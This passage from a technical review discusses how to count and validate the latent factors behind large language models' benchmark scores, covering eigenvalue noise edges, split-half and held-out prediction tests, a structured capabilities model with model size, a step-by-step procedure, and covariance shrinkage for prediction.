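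The count of eight components comes from a comparison with 100 shuffled tables. The first component is 12 times the shuffled level, and the eighth is only 1.03 times. This comparison removes most of the noise, but it counts anything that makes the answers of these 153 models correlate, including differences in task difficulty and similarities between models of the same family. The second component separates models specialised in code, such as Magicoder, from general-purpose ones. The sixth separates the Llama-3-70B family from models of the GPT-4 class.

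For the last count, Sha and Zhao split the models at random 50 times and compared the components from the two halves. The average correlation was 0.86 for the first component, 0.69 for the second and below 0.5 for all later ones. But each half has only about 76 models, which makes its components much noisier. Under the overlap formula for spiked models, real components of the observed sizes would correlate at about 0.94, 0.76 and 0.6 for the first three, 0.45 for the fourth and 0.3 for the eighth. The third component's correlation is somewhat lower than expected. Real components would correlate below 0.5 for the fourth to the eighth, so the split halves are weak evidence against those components.

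A component can also recur without being a broad ability. Huang and Gu chose three factors for a set of questions from six benchmarks because the structure stayed stable across random splits of the data. The third factor, which they call "misconception resistance", depends mostly on TruthfulQA. A trait that affects only one benchmark's questions would recur just as reliably, because every split contains many of those questions.

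### Held-out prediction

Zhu ran a structural test and a predictive test on the same 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, and got conflicting results. In the structural test, the second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the 95% limit of 1.57 from random data, so Zhu kept one factor. In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. To avoid leaking information, Zhu re-estimated the factors each time without the models whose scores were being predicted.

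For the four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, the three factors raised the predicted share of variance from 77% to 81%. The mean squared error fell by 0.037 on standardised scores, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The gain was almost identical with only one configuration per base model. Three factors also did better on seven of the other eight benchmarks. These results come from linear methods. The advantage reversed with decision-tree methods, which predicted less accurately overall.

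Zhu attributes the disagreement to the tests' different standards, since an eigenvalue must exceed a high threshold while a small gain in accuracy can be significant. Shadowing probably explains much of it. The first eigenvalue accounts for 9.53 of the total variance of 12, which leaves 2.47 and lowers the noise edge to about 0.41. The second eigenvalue is more than twice this lower edge. However, a single benchmark that follows the general factor poorly could also produce an eigenvalue of this size, so a proper test would require simulating one-factor data with each benchmark's own leftover variance.

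The predictive test is also inconclusive. Three factors can weight benchmarks unequally, while an average can't, and unequal weights could improve predictions even if there were only one ability. A fitted one-factor model would be a better comparison than an average, but Zhu tried only two to five factors. Zhu also tested the first of the three factors alone, and it predicted very badly, probably because rotation had divided the general factor among all three.

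*Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis* (2015) avoids this problem by comparing different numbers of factors directly. It leaves out a block of rows and columns together, predicts the block from the rest of the table, and chooses the number of factors with the lowest prediction error.

As with BenchPress, choosing the number of factors by prediction can still give fewer than exist, because a component must be stronger to improve an estimate than to be detected. Dobriban and Owen build this stricter threshold into one version of their method. In the example with forty benchmarks and fifty models, the threshold is about 2.4 for the second eigenvalue, compared with the corrected noise edge of 1.79. On their genetic data from 1,043 people, ordinary parallel analysis kept 212 factors and the stricter version kept four. The data cover 51 populations, so they think many factors may be real but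 most are too weak to estimate well.

A factor model can make useful predictions even if it is wrong. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) uses a few factors to predict how AI models would answer questions they have not yet attempted. It then corrects each model's estimated accuracy with the model's real answers to randomly chosen questions, which removes the bias even if the predictions are poor. The method does not require knowing the true number of factors, and it needed up to 46% fewer model runs than a standard method to identify the best model with 95% accuracy.

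### Adding model size to the factors

Kearns argues that a general factor could be a proxy for model size. Ordinary factor models ignore size, so Kearns combined them with scaling laws, which predict scores from size. In the resulting "structured capabilities model", each factor depends on the logarithm of the model's parameter count, but a model can be better or worse than its size predicts. Kearns used the Open LLM Leaderboard scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

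Kearns compared the new model with plain factor models only on how well they fit the data. On logit-transformed scores, the version with size had a better AIC, which penalises extra parameters (218,743 against 222,038; lower is better), but a slightly worse RMSEA (0.068 against 0.062). The better AIC shows that size helps explain the scores, but it doesn't show that the general factor is only size.

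Kearns bases that conclusion on how the factors divide the shared variance. In a plain factor model of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of it. In the structured model, which included size and used transformed scores, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that including size showed the dominant factor to be illusory. But a plain factor model of the same transformed scores, without size, gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change came almost entirely from transforming the scores and from how the analysis divided the variance among the factors.

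For the predictive test, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. The weakest 80% of models on the missing task then served to learn how these capabilities relate to it, and the strongest 20% served as the test. The average squared errors on the transformed scale were:

| Method | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws (principal components) | 1.473 |
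| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Size alone is clearly the worst predictor. The structured model beat the observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but Kearns reports that the difference is not significant (p = 0.64). That test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated, although they come from the same tasks. A paired test on the published errors gives a p-value of about 0.18, also not significant. One task, which asks when a person could have been somewhere, accounts for about 70% of the gap in error. Without it, the errors are 0.89 and 0.99.

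Kearns did not include plain factor models in this test, so it cannot show whether adding size to them improves predictions. Some closely related AI models probably also fall on opposite sides of the 80% split.

### A procedure for forty benchmarks and fifty models

An analyst with a table like the example could look for a second factor as follows:

1. Keep one model per family, chosen at random or by a rule set in advance. If the fifty models come from thirty families, q rises from 0.8 to 1.33.
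2. Transform the scores. For multiple-choice tests, use log((a − c)/(1 − a)), where a is the score and c is the success rate from guessing. Adjust scores at or below c first, because the formula is undefined there. Repeat the analysis with ranks.
3. Remove the date trend from each benchmark, but also keep the untreated version, because the trend may contain real ability.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the raw correlation matrix and the noise edge corrected for the general factor. With thirty models and a true correlation of 0.5, this edge is about 2.32 instead of 1.79.
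5. Fit a one-factor model and simulate at least 1,000 tables from it, giving each benchmark its own weight and leftover variance. Delete the cells that are missing from the real table and treat the gaps in the same way. Compare the real second eigenvalue with the simulated ones.
6. Resample the families, drawing a random member of each one selected, and check whether the second component keeps similar weights. Also leave out each family in turn.
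7. Leave out whole families, fit models with one and two factors to the rest, and predict each held-out model's score on one benchmark from its other scores. Report the errors for each benchmark separately.

Step 4 is a quick check when the table is complete, but if it disagrees with step 5, the analyst should rely on step 5. The simulation can include unequal variances, missing cells and, for single questions, the right-or-wrong format that made the noise edge misleading in the one-skill study of MMLU. If the data reject one factor, the analyst can fit two and repeat the step to test for a third.

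A rejection in step 5 still has several possible causes, because the simulation assumes that the remaining errors are independent. The resampling in step 6 can reveal a component that depends on one family. Weights are a better comparison than eigenvalues for this purpose, because drawing a family twice can duplicate a row and enlarge the later eigenvalues. Random halves would be too small for this table, because even a real second factor with a true eigenvalue of 2.0 would typically give weights that correlate at only about 0.5 between two halves of 25 models.

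The errors in step 7 need to be reported separately because a factor shared by only a few benchmarks barely changes the average. If three coding benchmarks have a residual correlation of 0.3 with each other, knowing two of them would reduce the unexplained variance of the third by about 14%, but the average reduction over all forty benchmarks would be only about 1%.

The analyst should also choose the main version of the analysis in advance. Two transformations, each with and without the date trend, give four chances to find a second factor. If each is tested at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive could be as high as 20%. Zhu, for example, set a threshold of 15 percentage points in advance for the effect of removing the date trend. The drop was 14.9 points, so Zhu reported the hypothesis as not supported.

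### Where a shrunk matrix helps

Shrinkage is most useful for prediction. Suppose an analyst uses the fifty models in the example to predict a new model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other thirty-nine. The large-table formulas give approximately these errors, as a share of the benchmark's variance:

| Method | Error variance |
| --- | --- |
| Raw correlation matrix | 2.5 |
| Predicting the benchmark's mean | 1.0 |
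| Shrinkage towards the identity, intensity 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Shrinkage towards constant correlation | 0.51 |
| True correlation matrix | 0.51 |

Predicting with the raw matrix is much worse than ignoring the other benchmarks. The best weight for each of the thirty-nine is 0.025, but the weights from the raw matrix are typically off by about 0.32, and many are negative. Shrinkage towards the identity reduces the typical error to about 0.12. A shrinkage intensity of 0.09 barely improves the correlations, but it has a large effect here because prediction, like portfolio choice, uses the inverse of the matrix. The same applies to anyone who uses regression weights to decide which benchmarks to run or how to combine them.

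Constant correlation does so well because the example has exactly that structure. With real data, the analyst can choose the target by cross-validation. Boileau, Hejazi and colleagues describe a way to do this in *Cross-Validated Loss-Based Covariance Matrix Estimator Selection in High Dimensions* (2022). They estimate the matrix with each candidate method on part of the data and measure its squared error on the rest. They tested this with 74 candidates on eight kinds of simulated data, including one in which all variables correlate at 0.5, with samples as small as 50. The selected estimator was at least as accurate as the best competing approach in every setting. At moderate sample sizes, it usually came close to the best candidate in the collection. The main exception was the data with equal correlations, so a benchmark analyst could lose some accuracy by choosing the method this way when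 the general factor is strong.

None of this helps count factors, so steps 4 to 6 need the raw correlations, and a shrunk matrix should be used only in step 7.
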